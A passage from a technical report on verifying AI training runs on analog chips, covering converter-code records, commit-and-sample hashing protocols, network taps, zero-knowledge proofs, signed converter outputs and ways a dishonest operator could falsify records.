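With 8-bit codes and s = 1, the record and the activations are the same size when n is twice the number of rows. GPT-3 has layers with 12,288 inputs, for which the record would be 24 times as large as the activations. The ratio of codes to error values in the backward pass is similar, but uses the number of outputs instead of n. Larger models usually have wider layers, so the record grows relative to the activations unless the arrays become taller too.

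When a layer spans several cores of the IBM chip, the cores already pass some partial results to their neighbours as 8-bit numbers. A raw record would take 24 bits for each of these results, and all of them would have to leave the chip, whereas now only the finished sum does.

### The energy of moving the codes

Wolters and colleagues note that conventional processors use far more energy to move data than to compute with it. Analog cores are meant to reduce that movement, but a recorder would bring some of it back.

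An efficient 8-bit conversion takes about 0.7 picojoules, according to the formula of Sun and colleagues. Moving the code off the chip would use as much energy as the conversion if the link used 0.09 picojoules per bit, but real links generally use more. Short connections between chips in one package can use a few tenths of a picojoule per bit, and connections to memory or other packages often use several picojoules per bit. At 1 picojoule per bit, moving a code would use 11 times as much energy as producing it.

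The added energy looks less extreme when compared with measurements from the IBM chip. One product on all 64 cores uses 0.86 microjoules, or about 52 picojoules per result, including the array, the input circuits and the converters. Sending the 24 raw bits of each result at 1 picojoule per bit would add 24 picojoules, an increase of nearly half. At 5 picojoules per bit, the transfer would use more than twice the energy of the multiplication.

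For the illustrative run of 10²⁵ operations, moving 13 zettabytes at 1 picojoule per bit would take 29 megawatt-hours. At the IBM chip's peak efficiency of 9.76 trillion operations per joule, the computation itself would take about 285 megawatt-hours, not counting the digital processing. Even at 5 picojoules per bit, the transfer would use only about half as much energy as the computation. Moving all the codes off the chips may therefore be practical, although storing them all is not.

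## Can the operator keep hashes instead of the full record?

An operator who keeps only hashes can't prove much about an analog run afterwards. A hash can confirm that a set of codes is the original one, but nobody can recover the codes from it. The operator can still delete most of the record if it first commits to all of it and the verifier then picks at random which parts to keep.

The operator of a digital training run doesn't need to store the hashed data if the run is repeatable, because rerunning it produces the same data. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) relies on this in its proposal for GPU clusters. For Llama 3.1 405B, a language model with 405 billion parameters, the GPUs would hash about 35 GB of intermediate values in every training step without archiving them. If the verifier later asks about a step,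 the operator loads the stored weights, reruns the step and gets the same values to the last bit.

Cankaya explains in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* that the data behind a hash must be either reproducible or stored. The operator cannot reproduce lost converter codes, so it has to store every code the verifier may still ask for.

### Commit first, draw afterwards

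The digital designs share a rule: the operator commits to everything first, and the verifier challenges random samples later. The protocol below applies this rule to converter codes and adds a deletion step. Before the run, the operator commits to the training data and settings. For each segment i, the two parties then do the following:

1. The operator saves a snapshot S_i at the start of the segment.
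2. During the segment, the chips write all their codes to a buffer, and the operator builds a Merkle tree over them with root R_i.
3. At the end, the operator saves the next snapshot, S_{i+1}, and computes h_i = H(h_{i−1} ‖ i ‖ H(S_i) ‖ R_i ‖ H(S_{i+1}) ‖ z_i), where z_i is a secret random number that prevents guessing.
4. The operator sends h_i to the verifier at once, and the verifier notes the time.
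5. A random draw selects the segment with probability q. If it is selected, the operator keeps S_i and the codes. If not, the operator deletes both.
6. The verifier later replays the selected segments from S_i and compares the hash of the result with H(S_{i+1}).

The draw must not come before the fourth step, because an operator who knew in advance which segments the verifier would never see could cheat in those.

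Neither side should control the draw, because an operator might suspect the verifier of choosing segments that contain valuable secrets. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) uses a coin-flip protocol for a similar problem. Each party commits to a random number, both reveal their numbers, and a bitwise XOR combines them into a result that neither could predict. For the draw, both parties could commit to long lists of numbers before the run and reveal one from each list after every h_i. If a party refuses to reveal a number, the other has to treat the refusal as a failed check.

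Every segment needs its own snapshot, even though the operator will delete most of them. In a digital run, a verifier can start from any earlier snapshot and compute forward to the segment of interest. In an analog run, the verifier also needs the recorded codes of every segment in between. If the operator has deleted the codes of segment 41, nobody can compute from S_41 to the start of segment 42. The operator should still keep the short inner hashes of all segments, because they let the verifier check that each segment starts with the snapshot that ended the previous one.

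An operator could use a fake crash to hide cheating. Real crashes are common: according to figures that Cankaya and colleagues cite, the training of Llama 3 on 16,384 GPUs was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days. After a crash, the operator returns to an earlier snapshot and trains the lost stretch again. An operator who has altered a segment and then sees the draw select it could therefore fake a crash and repeat the segment honestly. To prevent this, abandoned segments have to stay in the hash chain, and the operator has to keep their codes if the draw selects them. Losing the codes of a selected segment can't be an excuse either. Cankaya and colleagues count missing data as a failed challenge, so an honest operator would be wise to keep two copies.

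### Storage and the chance of detection

Suppose the operator alters m segments in a way that a replay would reveal. Each one escapes selection with probability 1 − q, so the verifier catches at least one with probability

1 − (1 − q)^m.

At q = 0.1%, the verifier catches an operator who alters 1,000 segments with 63% probability, and one who alters 5,000 with 99.3%.

At the same rate, the 13-zettabyte record of the illustrative run of 10²⁵ operations shrinks to 13 exabytes plus snapshots. The 13 exabytes are about 4% of the hard-disk capacity that manufacturers shipped in one quarter of 2024. Each snapshot is much smaller than the codes of a segment. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues put the weights of Llama 3.1 405B at 810 GB. A full snapshot of that model, with the weights and Adam's two running averages in FP32, takes 4.9 TB.

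The buffer has to hold all the codes from the start of a segment until the draw. A chip produces 7 TB in 60 seconds at 117 GB a second. A 100-day run would need about 12,900 such chips, and their buffers would hold 90 petabytes in total.

Shorter segments improve the protocol considerably. The figures in the table hold if q is 0.1% and the draw takes place ten seconds after a segment ends. In every row, the operator keeps 13 exabytes of codes.

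| Segment length | Segments in the run | Segments kept | Snapshots kept | Buffer per chip | Chance of detection if 0.1% of segments are altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 s | 172,800 | 173 | 0.8 PB | 7.0 TB | 16% |
| 10 s | 864,000 | 864 | 4.2 PB | 2.3 TB | 58% |
| 1 s | 8,640,000 | 8,640 | 42 PB | 1.3 TB | 99.98% |

The last column improves because the same share of the run consists of more segments, and each is a separate chance of detection. Cankaya and colleagues make the same calculation from the number of checks. In their example, 3,200 random challenges detect misreporting in 0.1% of records with 96% probability, however many records there are.

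A segment can't easily be shorter than a training step, which Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues assume takes about a second. Saving a snapshot every second would add roughly 0.4 GB a second per chip, which is little compared with the codes.

Sampling doesn't save the energy of moving the codes. One second of codes is far more than a chip's own memory can hold, so they all have to be stored off the chip until the draw. Solid-state drives used as buffers would wear out quickly. If eight 30 TB drives share the codes of one chip, the chip overwrites each drive about 42 times a day. A drive rated for one full write a day for five years would reach its limit in about six weeks. Ordinary working memory doesn't wear out like this but costs much more per terabyte, which is another reason to use short segments and draw quickly.

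### What sampling misses

Random sampling is unlikely to catch rare changes. If the operator adds undeclared data to a single segment, the verifier has a 99.9% chance of missing it. To raise the chance of detection to one half, the operator would have to keep half the record, or 6.5 zettabytes.

Cankaya argues that a moderate chance of detection can be enough between states, because a country that wants to keep its violation secret loses if it fails a single check. Cheating stops being worthwhile when the probability of detection times the loss from getting caught exceeds the expected gain. This argument is good when cheating requires altering thousands of segments, but much weaker when the operator could train a hidden behaviour into a model with a small amount of data.

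The verifier also can't choose a different sample after the operator deletes the rest of the record. In Cankaya's system, the verifier can challenge any old record at any time and examine it with better software than existed when the operator made it. But in an analog run, a verifier who later becomes suspicious of a particular week can examine only the 0.1% of that week's data that the operator kept.

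Accidental hardware errors can also make an honest operator's replay fail. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite rates of about one silent data corruption per 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours. If the digital circuits of analog chips failed equally often, the illustrative run would contain about 300 to 3,000 such errors, and up to about three of them would fall into the selected segments. If the verifier allows three failed replays to avoid accusing honest operators, the chance of catching an operator who altered 5,000 segments falls from 99.3% to about 73%. Cankaya proposes an agreed procedure of increasingly detailed investigation that must end in a finding of either technical error or malice, but he leaves the details open.

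The formula also doesn't cover invented codes, which replay without error if the operator commits to them in time.

### Where to compute the hash

The sampling protocol would work even if the operator's own software computed the hashes, because the protocol uses them only to fix the codes before the sample is drawn. But the location of the hash engine determines how much evidence the verifier has that the codes came from a converter.

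| Place of the hash engine | What the hash covers | What the verifier has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| In the converter block | Codes as they leave the converters | The design and manufacture of this block in every chip |
| Elsewhere on the chip | Codes after they have passed through other circuits | The same for all circuits on the way, and usually the firmware |
| At a network tap | Whatever crosses the cable | Simple optical parts and the verifier's own hash processor |
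| On the operator's server | Whatever the operator supplies | Nothing, but there is no evidence of origin |

A hash engine in the converter block gives the best evidence, but rival states would find it hard to trust. The block would need to sign its hashes with a secret key, or the operator could forge them. Someone would also have to check that the manufacturer had built the block as designed. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey for the claim that no single inspection technique gives sufficient assurance against a highly capable adversary. For example, a saboteur can alter the chemical doping of a few transistors without adding gates or changing the layout.

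Speed is less of an obstacle. *A Case for Superconducting Accelerators* (2019) describes a typical engine for SHA-256, a common hash function, which splits the data into 64-byte blocks and runs 64 rounds on each. At one round per clock cycle and 400 MHz, the top speed of the IBM chip's digital unit, the engine would hash 0.4 GB a second. If the example chip has 64 cores like IBM's, each core produces 1.8 GB of codes a second and would need five engines.

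SHA-3 suits this task better. *A Standalone FPGA-based Miner for Lyra2REv2 Cryptocurrencies* (2019) presents a cryptocurrency miner built on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the user can rewire. The miner runs Keccak, SHA-3's central function, in 24 cycles at 375 MHz. SHA-3 with a 256-bit output takes in 136 bytes each time Keccak runs, so one engine at the miner's speed would hash 2.1 GB a second, enough for a whole core.

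Hashing outside the chip is possible too, but many existing devices are too slow:

| Device | Hashing speed | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA BlueField-3 network processor | 10 GB/s | Software on the device |
| Marvell OCTEON 10 network processor | 12–25 GB/s | Dedicated circuits |
| Twelve SHA-3 engines on an FPGA | 51 GB/s | Estimate |
| FPGA built as a network tap | Over 100 GB/s | Design target |

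The FPGA estimate in the third row comes from Cankaya and colleagues, and the other figures come from Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues. The twelve engines would use about 13% of the logic of an FPGA that costs around $4,000. Keeping up with one example chip would take 28 of them.

Few energy measurements isolate a single hash engine. The FPGA miner used 0.80 microjoules per result, but each result required a chain of six hash functions, so the figure is a poor estimate for Keccak alone. Bitcoin miners are a better guide because they compute almost nothing but SHA-256. Bitmain specifies 17.5 joules per trillion hashes for its Antminer S21. Each hash takes about two passes over a 64-byte block, so hashing uses about 0.14 picojoules per byte. By comparison, an 8-bit conversion uses about 0.7 picojoules, and moving the resulting code off the chip uses 8 picojoules, at 1 picojoule per bit.

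A hashing engine on an analog chip would probably use more energy than a miner, which runs at very low voltage and exploits the similarity of its inputs. *Inhale* (2022) notes that earlier SHA-3 accelerators did not combine high speed with short delays, low energy use and small size. But even if hashing a code took ten times the miner's energy, it would take much less than moving the code.

### Network taps

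A tap requires the least trust because it sits on a cable outside the operator's chips. Cankaya and colleagues propose a gateway on the links between a data centre and the outside world. It uses random numbers from the coin-flip protocol to overwrite the parts of each packet's header where the operator could hide messages. It also releases packets on a fixed schedule so that their timing can't carry a message. A processor that the verifier trusts then hashes the contents.

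The hashes travel to the verifier through an optical fibre with a splitter, which gives the operator a copy. The operator can recompute the hashes to confirm that nothing else leaves the building. The simplest splitter is two glass fibres fused together, so both sides can inspect it under a microscope and neither has to trust the other's processors.

The gateway exists only as a design, although stock exchanges and military networks already use similar components. The operator has to store all the hashed data, which is affordable for the traffic that Cankaya and colleagues consider. They estimate that a data centre with 100,000 GPUs serving a chatbot sends out about 40 GB a second, or at most 1,260 petabytes a year, and that the hard disks to store a year's traffic would cost about €22.5 million. A single example analog chip produces almost three times as much data in converter codes.

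A tap at the data centre's boundary would not capture these codes. On the IBM chip, they don't leave the core, and most results that leave a chip stay inside the data centre. Cankaya explains that taps for training must either surround the whole cluster or capture the traffic between its servers. He expects the second option to be practical only if the taps randomly sample the optical signal, because the data rates are so high. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues also place their taps between servers, so they miss the traffic between GPUs in the same server.

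An operator could deliberately send the codes past a tap. At 117 GB a second, each chip would need three 400-gigabit-per-second links, and the illustrative run would need almost 39,000 links in total. The tap would show when the codes crossed the cable, but a chip could send invented codes as easily as real ones.

Taps are more useful for hashing the ordinary traffic between servers. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues include them because an operator could otherwise commit to a consistent training run that never took place on the cluster. Replaying a selected segment of an analog run should reproduce the messages that the taps hashed during the run. An operator inventing the converter codes would therefore have to do so fast enough to send matching messages during the run. For this check, the verifier needs to know exactly how the software turns gradients and activations into packets. On GPU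 clusters, the format depends on settings and isn't publicly fixed, which Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list among their most important unsolved problems.

### Replay in a sealed facility

A replay needs the weights, the training data and the codes, and an operator will not want to hand these to a rival. But the hashes are safe to share if the hashed data are hard to guess. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a verifier with one specialized chip could try likely sequences and, within a month, recover hashed text of fewer than seven tokens. Converter codes contain noise, which makes them much harder to guess. With noise of one converter step, someone who knows the weights and the input would still have to guess about 1,000 random bits to recover the 512 codes of a single product.

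For the replay, Cankaya proposes a sealed auditing facility inside the operator's data centre. It contains at least three small computer clusters from different supply chains, one trusted by the operator, one by the verifier and one by a third party. All three receive the same data and run the same check. The results leave the facility only if they match, and contain little more than the hashes of any data that failed the check. The verifier could still use its cluster to leak data one bit at a time by deliberately causing mismatches, so the parties need to limit how many are allowed.

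The heavy computation can run on untrusted AI chips. A small trusted circuit gives the chips the inputs but withholds the result that the operator claims, so they can't copy it. For an analog run, the inputs would be the starting snapshot, the training data and the codes, and the withheld result would be the hash of the final snapshot.

Moving the codes would probably take longer than repeating the arithmetic. A one-second segment of the illustrative run contains 1.5 petabytes of codes, which would take about four hours to enter the facility at 100 GB a second. If the chips computed the weight gradient digitally, a B200 GPU could repeat that work in a few minutes at peak speed, although reproducing the exact rounding could slow it down. Transferring 8,640 selected segments would keep one facility busy for four years, so the operator would need several facilities or faster links. If the verifier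 replays only some of the selected segments, q in the detection formula has to be the share it replays.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

Cankaya's fallback is a zero-knowledge proof, which lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. For a converter record, the operator would prove that it knows two snapshots and a list of codes that match the published hash, and that the declared training step, run with these codes, leads from one snapshot to the other. The verifier would see only the hash and the proof.

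Such proofs have so far been extremely expensive for neural networks. Baker and colleagues reported an estimate that the proofs would make training about 500,000 times as expensive. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that the operator's extra cost during training could be only about 2 to 10%. In their design, the operator runs a selected step again on ordinary GPUs and proves only that the results are consistent with the committed hashes. The proof checks 4,605 random entries of most matrix products rather than every number, which would almost certainly reveal an error if at least 1% of the entries were wrong.

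The estimate of 2 to 10% comes from a proposal that nobody has tested as a whole system. Most of it is the overhead of making GPU training repeatable, which the researchers measured at 1.6 to 8.2% on a model with 7 billion parameters. The overhead of hashing is an estimate. Proving one complete training step of the 405-billion-parameter model would take about seven hours on 1,024 GPUs and cost around $14,000, so the verifier would request only a few such proofs and many smaller ones. The researchers expect a working prototype in about 36 months. They also acknowledge that nobody has produced a zero-knowledge proof of the backward pass of a full language model in the arithmetic that GPUs use, and that failing to produce one would force them to redesign the protocol.

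For an analog run, the operator would have to keep the codes for the proof, as for any other check. The proof could require less computation because it would use the analog products from the record instead of checking them. The amount of computation depends on the number of constraints, the elementary equations that the proof has to satisfy. In the GPU design, checking one output of a layer with 16,384 inputs takes 16,384 multiply-adds at about 90 constraints each, or 1.5 million constraints. On a core with 256 rows, the same output is the sum of 64 codes. Proving that one code belongs to the committed Merkle tree takes about 1,500 constraints, so all 64 would take 96,000, plus a few more to add them up. This reduction is possible only because the proof doesn't check whether the analog core multiplied correctly. A digitally computed weight gradient would still need the full check.

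The number of constraints depends heavily on the hash function. The figure of 1,500 applies to Poseidon, a hash function designed for such proofs. SHA-256 is easy to build into a chip, but each pass takes 7,500 constraints instead of Poseidon's 75, so proving that a block belongs to a tree with 20 levels takes about 150,000. An output that needed 64 separate proofs would take 9.6 million constraints, more than checking the multiplication itself. A recorder that uses SHA-256 should therefore write an output's 64 codes next to each other, so that they share a block and need only one proof.

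## What does an exact replay prove, and what does it leave unverified?

An exact replay proves that the operator's digital arithmetic was correct. If the replay of segment i succeeds, the declared program F, starting from the committed snapshot S_i and using the committed data D_i and codes c_i, produces the next committed snapshot:

S_{i+1} = F(S_i, D_i, c_i).

If analog devices store the weights, the replay confirms digital values such as accumulators and pulse commands instead. In neither case does the proof depend on where the codes came from. To conclude that an analog core did its part of the training, the verifier would also need to know that each code is the result of

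ADC(Wx + ξ)

for the claimed weights W, the claimed input x and noise ξ of a plausible size. A replay doesn't test this.

Baker and colleagues say a verifier should look for faithfulness in a declared computation, meaning that running it gives the claimed results, and uniqueness, meaning that nobody could in practice have produced a faithful declaration without doing the declared work. A replay tests faithfulness to the last bit, but it is poor evidence of uniqueness because, even with the program and data fixed, every possible list of converter codes leads to some set of final weights and replays correctly.

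For digital training, Shavit suggests that the operator commit to the data and hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) before the run. Nobody knows then which weights the chip will log, so the operator can't tailor the data to fit them. The same commitment is useful for an analog run, but it can't include the converter's output codes, which don't exist yet. Shavit sees a similar difficulty in online reinforcement learning, where the training data are generated only during the run.

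The program also needs checking, because a replay repeats its flaws. Haeberlen and colleagues note that this is why their audits can't find bugs in the agreed software. A deliberate flaw would also replay perfectly, such as the one in a program Baker and colleagues describe, which is presented as training code but just overwrites the model's weights with values hidden in the data file.

### One altered code

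In the earlier example with weights (0.5, 0.25), input (1, 2) and desired output 2, code 11 led to the new weights (0.59, 0.43).

Suppose the record contains 25 instead of 11. The output is then 2.5 and the error is 2.5 − 2 = 0.5. With the learning rate of 0.1, the new weights are

(0.5 − 0.1 · 0.5 · 1, 0.25 − 0.1 · 0.5 · 2) = (0.45, 0.15).

If the operator has committed to code 25 and to these weights, the replay passes. The verifier would notice the mismatch only by estimating the product, which should give a code of about 10.

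The replay can succeed even when the recorded code is inconsistent with the weights. If the starting weights were (3, −7), the ideal output would be −11.0, and code 11 would be clearly wrong. The replay would still add 0.09 and 0.18 and confirm (3.09, −6.82) as the new weights. The recorded codes replace every product in which the weights would have appeared, so with a simple optimizer and fixed scale factors, the replayed change from one snapshot to the next doesn't depend on the weights.

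An exact match can therefore be weaker evidence than an approximate one. In Shavit's procedure for digital chips, the verifier accepts small differences but recomputes all the products, so the weights and data have to be consistent with each other.

### What the data determine in a deeper network

The declared data do restrict the result somewhat. In the example, the input is (1, 2), so any code changes the second weight twice as much as the first. No code could therefore lead to (0.6, 0.25), where only the first weight has changed.

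In a network with several layers, the inputs and errors that make up a digitally computed gradient come from different places:

| Layer | Input to the layer | Error at its output |
|---|---|---|
| First | Declared data | Depends on recorded codes |
| Middle | Depends on recorded codes | Depends on recorded codes |
| Last | Depends on recorded codes | Declared label and recorded output |

Each row of the first layer's gradient is a weighted sum of the declared inputs, and the codes determine only how much each input counts. This restricts the gradient less as the batch grows. With a second input of (1, 0), the two inputs could be combined to produce any change to the two weights. But if a pixel is black, with value 0, in every declared image, the gradient for its first-layer weights is always zero, however large the batch. Similarly, a language model's input table has a row of numbers for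 each token, and the row for a token that never occurs in the declared text gets no gradient unless the model also uses the table to compute its output.

In the last layer, the label limits the error. Language models usually turn their outputs into probabilities, and the error for each token is its probability, minus 1 if the token is correct. If the recorded outputs give three tokens probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 and the first is correct, the errors are −0.8, 0.5 and 0.3. Other codes could change these numbers, but they can't make the correct token's error positive. The update therefore always favours the declared answer given the activations that enter the last layer, but those activations depend on the codes of earlier layers and may have nothing to do with the declared text.

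The middle layers have no such anchor. Their codes are still partly constrained, because the digital part applies the same nonlinear function in both directions. If a forward code leads to a negative value that the function sets to zero, the error passing back through that point is also zero, whatever the backward code. But on a core with 256 rows, a batch of four million tokens produces about 16,000 forward codes for every weight in a layer. There is no obvious reason why some list of codes couldn't lead to any desired weights, though the number of codes doesn't prove that one could.

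Mirage and the Tiki-Taka algorithms take the gradient itself from converter codes, so even the first layer's updates do not have to be combinations of the declared inputs.

The freedom in the middle layers also weakens one of Shavit's arguments. Each of his chips logs only the weights it holds, so an operator might invent the rest of the network. He considers this difficult because the invented layers would have to produce exactly the right inputs and errors for the logged part throughout training. In an analog replay, these values come from the record, and the neighbouring layers need not be able to produce them.

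A verifier can still test whether training had its usual effects. Baker and colleagues list several such tests, mostly from earlier work on digital training. For instance, the weights should not jump abruptly, and a model should fit its most recent training data unusually well. In the example, the honest update raises the ideal output from 1.0 to 1.45, closer to the desired 2, while the update with code 25 lowers it to 0.75. One bad update proves little, since honest training also produces some, but thousands would be suspicious. Researchers have tested such methods only to a limited extent, and not on analog runs.

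### How false codes get into the record

Someone could use firmware on the chip or software on the operator's server to change a code after the converter produces it but before the operator commits to it.

The converter can also work correctly while its input signal is wrong. The core may hold different weights or receive different inputs than the operator claims. The signal could also be wrong without any fraud, for example because a column is broken, and the replay would reproduce the effect on the weights without revealing the fault.

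Finally, the codes may come from other hardware. A GPU cluster could train a model on the declared data, add simulated noise to the products and write a convincing record. The model might be good and each code might fit the claimed weights and inputs, but the analog chips would not have done the training and would have been free to do something else. Checking the products against the weights would not reveal this.

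### Signing codes inside the converter

A hash engine in the converter block could sign the codes with a secret key before any other circuit can change them. The engine would sign one hash per training step, because signing each code separately, as Haeberlen and colleagues propose for keystrokes, is practical only at low rates.

Research on phones and cameras has dealt with the same problem. According to *I Am a Sensor and I Approve This Message*, users can fabricate sensor readings fairly easily. *Software Abstractions for Trusted Sensors* (Liu, Saroiu and colleagues, 2012) argues that signing the readings is not enough. Some GPS receivers have a simulation mode that reports invented positions, and a signature would make such a position look genuine. The signature therefore has to cover the sensor's settings too, which for a camera include the exposure, flash mode and resolution.

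For a converter, the corresponding settings would be the gain, the calibration registers and any test mode that outputs preset codes. The signature should also cover the core's identity and a running number for each conversion. If an operator repeated a multiplication and recorded only the most convenient result, the recorded numbers would have a gap. The verifier could supply a fresh random value for the converter to include in each signature, to prevent the operator from reusing old codes. Baker and colleagues mention such values as a way to prove that a result is no older than the value.

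Cropping a signed photo invalidates its signature, so Liu and colleagues need protected software that checks the original signature and then makes the change. Converter codes largely avoid this problem because a replay starts from the signed raw codes and repeats all later processing. The software that did the processing during the run therefore needs no special protection.

| How the false code arises | Replay alone | Replay with signed codes |
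|---|---|---|
| Change after conversion | Not detected if the operator commits to the changed code | Detected |
| False signal before conversion | Not detected | Not detected |
| Record from other hardware | Not detected | Detected if the key has never left the converter block |

A signature can't show that the measured signal was the right one. Liu and colleagues exclude this problem from their design and give the example of a lighter next to a temperature sensor. The sensor correctly measures and signs a temperature far above the room's.

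A chip designer could narrow this gap by having the chip also sign a hash of the numbers that enter the digital-to-analog converters and, if the core loads its weights from digital memory, a hash of those weights. A replay recomputes these numbers exactly, so the hashes must match exactly and the operator wouldn't have to store the numbers. The short analog path from the array's inputs to the analog-to-digital converter would remain unverified. In a core that stores weights as conductances, the hash could cover only the programming commands, so the actual weights would remain unverified too.

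All of this depends on the key staying secret. Liu and colleagues assume that the manufacturer installs it safely, and they exclude physical attacks on the security hardware. One way to protect a key is to derive it from tiny random differences between chips instead of storing it. Haider, Hoeberl and Rinner (2016) used such differences in the design of a trusted camera sensor. But even a secret key doesn't help if the device signs data it shouldn't. heise online's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication* (2025) reports that Nikon suspended its photo authentication service after a user got around the check on one of its cameras. According to Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*, the company then decided to revoke every certificate it had issued.

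An operator under inspection owns the chips and can attack them for as long as it likes. Shavit assumes that a well-resourced operator can defeat a chip's signing mechanism, but expects most such attacks to leave physical damage that an inspector would find, so the verifier inspects a random sample of chips. For a digital training run of about 10²⁵ operations and an operator with 100,000 H100 GPUs, he calculates that 771 inspections a year would give a 90% chance of examining an incriminating chip. On an analog chip, the inspector would also have to examine the wiring that leads into the converters, because tampering there could change the signal without touching the signing key.

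### Which rules a replay can support

Rules for AI training can concern the data, the settings, the amount of training or the finished model's abilities. The verifier can check abilities by testing the committed final weights directly, without a replay. A replay is more relevant to rules about how the operator produced the weights. The table assumes that the verifier has replayed enough segments and that unsigned codes could be false.

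| Rule | Does a replay support it? |
|---|---|
| Hyperparameters | Yes, as settings of the declared program |
| Number of steps | Yes, for the updates in the declared run |
| Declared data | Only with a check of the core |
| Total compute | Only with a check of the core, and only for the declared run |
| Absence of hidden work | No |

The replay supports the first two rules only in a rather formal sense. In the example, a learning rate of 0.2 with code 11 would change the weights by (0.18, 0.36). A learning rate of 0.1 with code 2 makes the same change, so false codes can make the declared learning rate act like a higher one. False codes could also weaken a limit on the number of steps by combining the effect of several real steps into one declared step. Without a check of the core, the verifier knows which settings the program used and how many updates it made, but not whether these had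 their normal effect.

The operator could also declare one long run as several short ones, each starting where the last one ended. To prevent this, Shavit proposes requiring every run to start from random weights that the verifier can regenerate from a short seed. This works for weights in digital memory, but not for conductances, because a seed doesn't determine their exact starting values.

If a rule restricts training data, a replay can confirm that the program read the declared files in the declared order. This would catch an operator who openly declared prohibited data. However, the recorded converter codes could still have come from computations on other data, which would then influence the weights without appearing in any file. Only a check of the analog core could link the weights to the declared files.

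The verifier can use the size of the network and the number of training examples to calculate how many operations the declared program requires. In the design of Wu and colleagues, about two thirds of these operations are assigned to the analog core, but the replay doesn't show that the core carried them out. Baker and colleagues warn that operators may exaggerate the declared work to explain why their chips were busy. An operator could invent codes to claim a large analog computation without performing it. A GPU could also produce codes that pass a check of the core, so enforcing a rule about the use of particular chips requires signatures as well.

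The record does not include hidden work, which Baker and colleagues divide into undeclared use of known data centres and the use of unknown ones. Signed conversion numbers could help detect the first kind. If a core's counter has advanced by a billion and the declared runs account for only 900 million conversions, the operator has to explain the other 100 million. Digital work on the same chip would not advance the counter, so the verifier would still need other evidence to detect it, such as power measurements.

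Finding unknown data centres requires tracking the chips. Shavit considers this feasible for advanced digital chips because fewer than two dozen factories could make chips at 14 nanometres or smaller in 2023. Analog chips may be harder to track. Lee and colleagues built their small training array with a much older 130-nanometre process, and if larger analog chips can use such processes, many more factories could make them.

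Baker and colleagues point out that a verification system is about as strong as its weakest part, because a dishonest operator will cheat there. If nobody checks the core, a more exact digital replay adds little protection against an operator willing to falsify codes.

### When the operator is trusted

The gap matters much less to engineers who record their own training run, because they have no reason to falsify the codes. If the loss suddenly rises at step 41,000, they can replay the steps since the last snapshot as often as they like, recording more intermediate values each time. Haeberlen and colleagues note that a replay also allows analysis tools that are too slow to use during the original run.

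The replay helps locate the fault. If it doesn't match the original run, something went wrong in the digital hardware or the recording, or the program isn't fully deterministic. If it matches, the cause is in the program, the data or the codes. Engineers can then look for a core whose codes changed around the time the fault appeared, for example because a column failed.

A replay is less useful for testing a repair. If the engineers in the example want to know what would have happened with a learning rate of 0.05, they can still use code 11 for the first update, which gives the weights (0.545, 0.34). But the next recorded code comes from a multiplication with the weights (0.59, 0.43), for which the ideal output was 1.45. With the new weights, the ideal output would be 1.225. From then on, the engineers need the chip again, or a simulator. They can still use the recording to test changes that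 don't affect the core's inputs or weights, such as changes to the statistics that the program reports.

Researchers could also publish the codes with their results, so that others could recompute the final weights and find mistakes in the digital processing without owning the chip. They would still have to repeat the experiment on other chips to learn whether the method is reliable, because a replay always contains the noise of the original run. For small experiments, the record would be easy to share. The network of Nandakumar and colleagues had 250 hidden neurons and 10 outputs, so a parallel analog core would produce 510 codes per training image, 260 in the forward pass and 250 in the backward pass. At one byte each, the codes from one pass through all 60,000 images would take up about 31 MB.

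## Can the record be used to check the analog core?

A verifier can use the record to check the analog core to within its noise, provided the core loads its weights from digital memory. A replay takes the recorded codes as given, but it also computes the exact weights W and the exact input x of every analog product. The verifier can therefore compute Wx digitally, subtract it from the recorded output y, and see whether the difference is small enough to be noise:

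y − Wx = ξ.

Each product can be tested separately. In a replay, the next product starts from the recorded codes, so its input is exact again and the tolerance only has to cover the noise of one multiplication. In Shavit's procedure for digital chips, the tolerance has to cover all the differences that build up over k training steps.

### Recomputing sampled products

The simplest check is to recompute some of the outputs. In the example with weights (0.5, 0.25) and input (1, 2), the ideal output is 1.0. With a tolerance of 0.2, or two converter steps, the verifier rejects the false code 25, which stands for 2.5 and passed the replay. It accepts any output from 0.8 to 1.2, including the genuine 1.1. The operator can still choose among the five codes in that range, which lead to new weights between (0.58, 0.41) and (0.62, 0.49).

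Recomputing one output of a core with 256 rows takes 256 multiply-adds. If the operator has altered 1% of the outputs by more than the tolerance, a random sample of 459 outputs will include at least one altered output with 99% probability, and checking the sample takes about 118,000 multiply-adds. The verifier doesn't have to match any particular rounding method, because rounding differences are tiny compared with analog noise.

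Checking every product makes sense for a segment that the verifier replays anyway. One second of the illustrative run of 10²⁵ operations contains about 7.7 × 10¹⁷ analog multiplication operations. A B200 GPU could repeat these in about six minutes at peak speed, much less time than it takes to move the segment's codes into the auditing facility.

Choosing the tolerance is harder. If the noise is Gaussian with a standard deviation of one step, about 63 honest codes in a million are more than four steps off. That one-second segment has 1.5 × 10¹⁵ codes, so about 95 billion honest codes would exceed a tolerance of four steps, and about two would exceed a tolerance of eight. A verifier who checks this many codes should therefore compare the whole distribution of errors with the expected one instead of rejecting a segment because of a single code. For example, it would be suspicious if 200 codes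 in a million were more than four steps off.

The verifier also needs to know how noisy the core is. An operator has an incentive to exaggerate the noise, since a wider tolerance leaves more room for false codes. The verifier should measure the noise on a random sample of the chips and set the tolerance before the run. Some of the error isn't random, such as the error from voltage drop along the wires. The verifier can include this effect in the model of the core, which takes more computation, or allow for it with a wider tolerance.

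### One random sum instead of many outputs

A verifier can check many outputs at once with a method by the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds. Let W be a 256 × 256 matrix, and let r be a list of 256 random signs, each +1 or −1. If y = Wx, then

rᵀy = (rᵀW)x.

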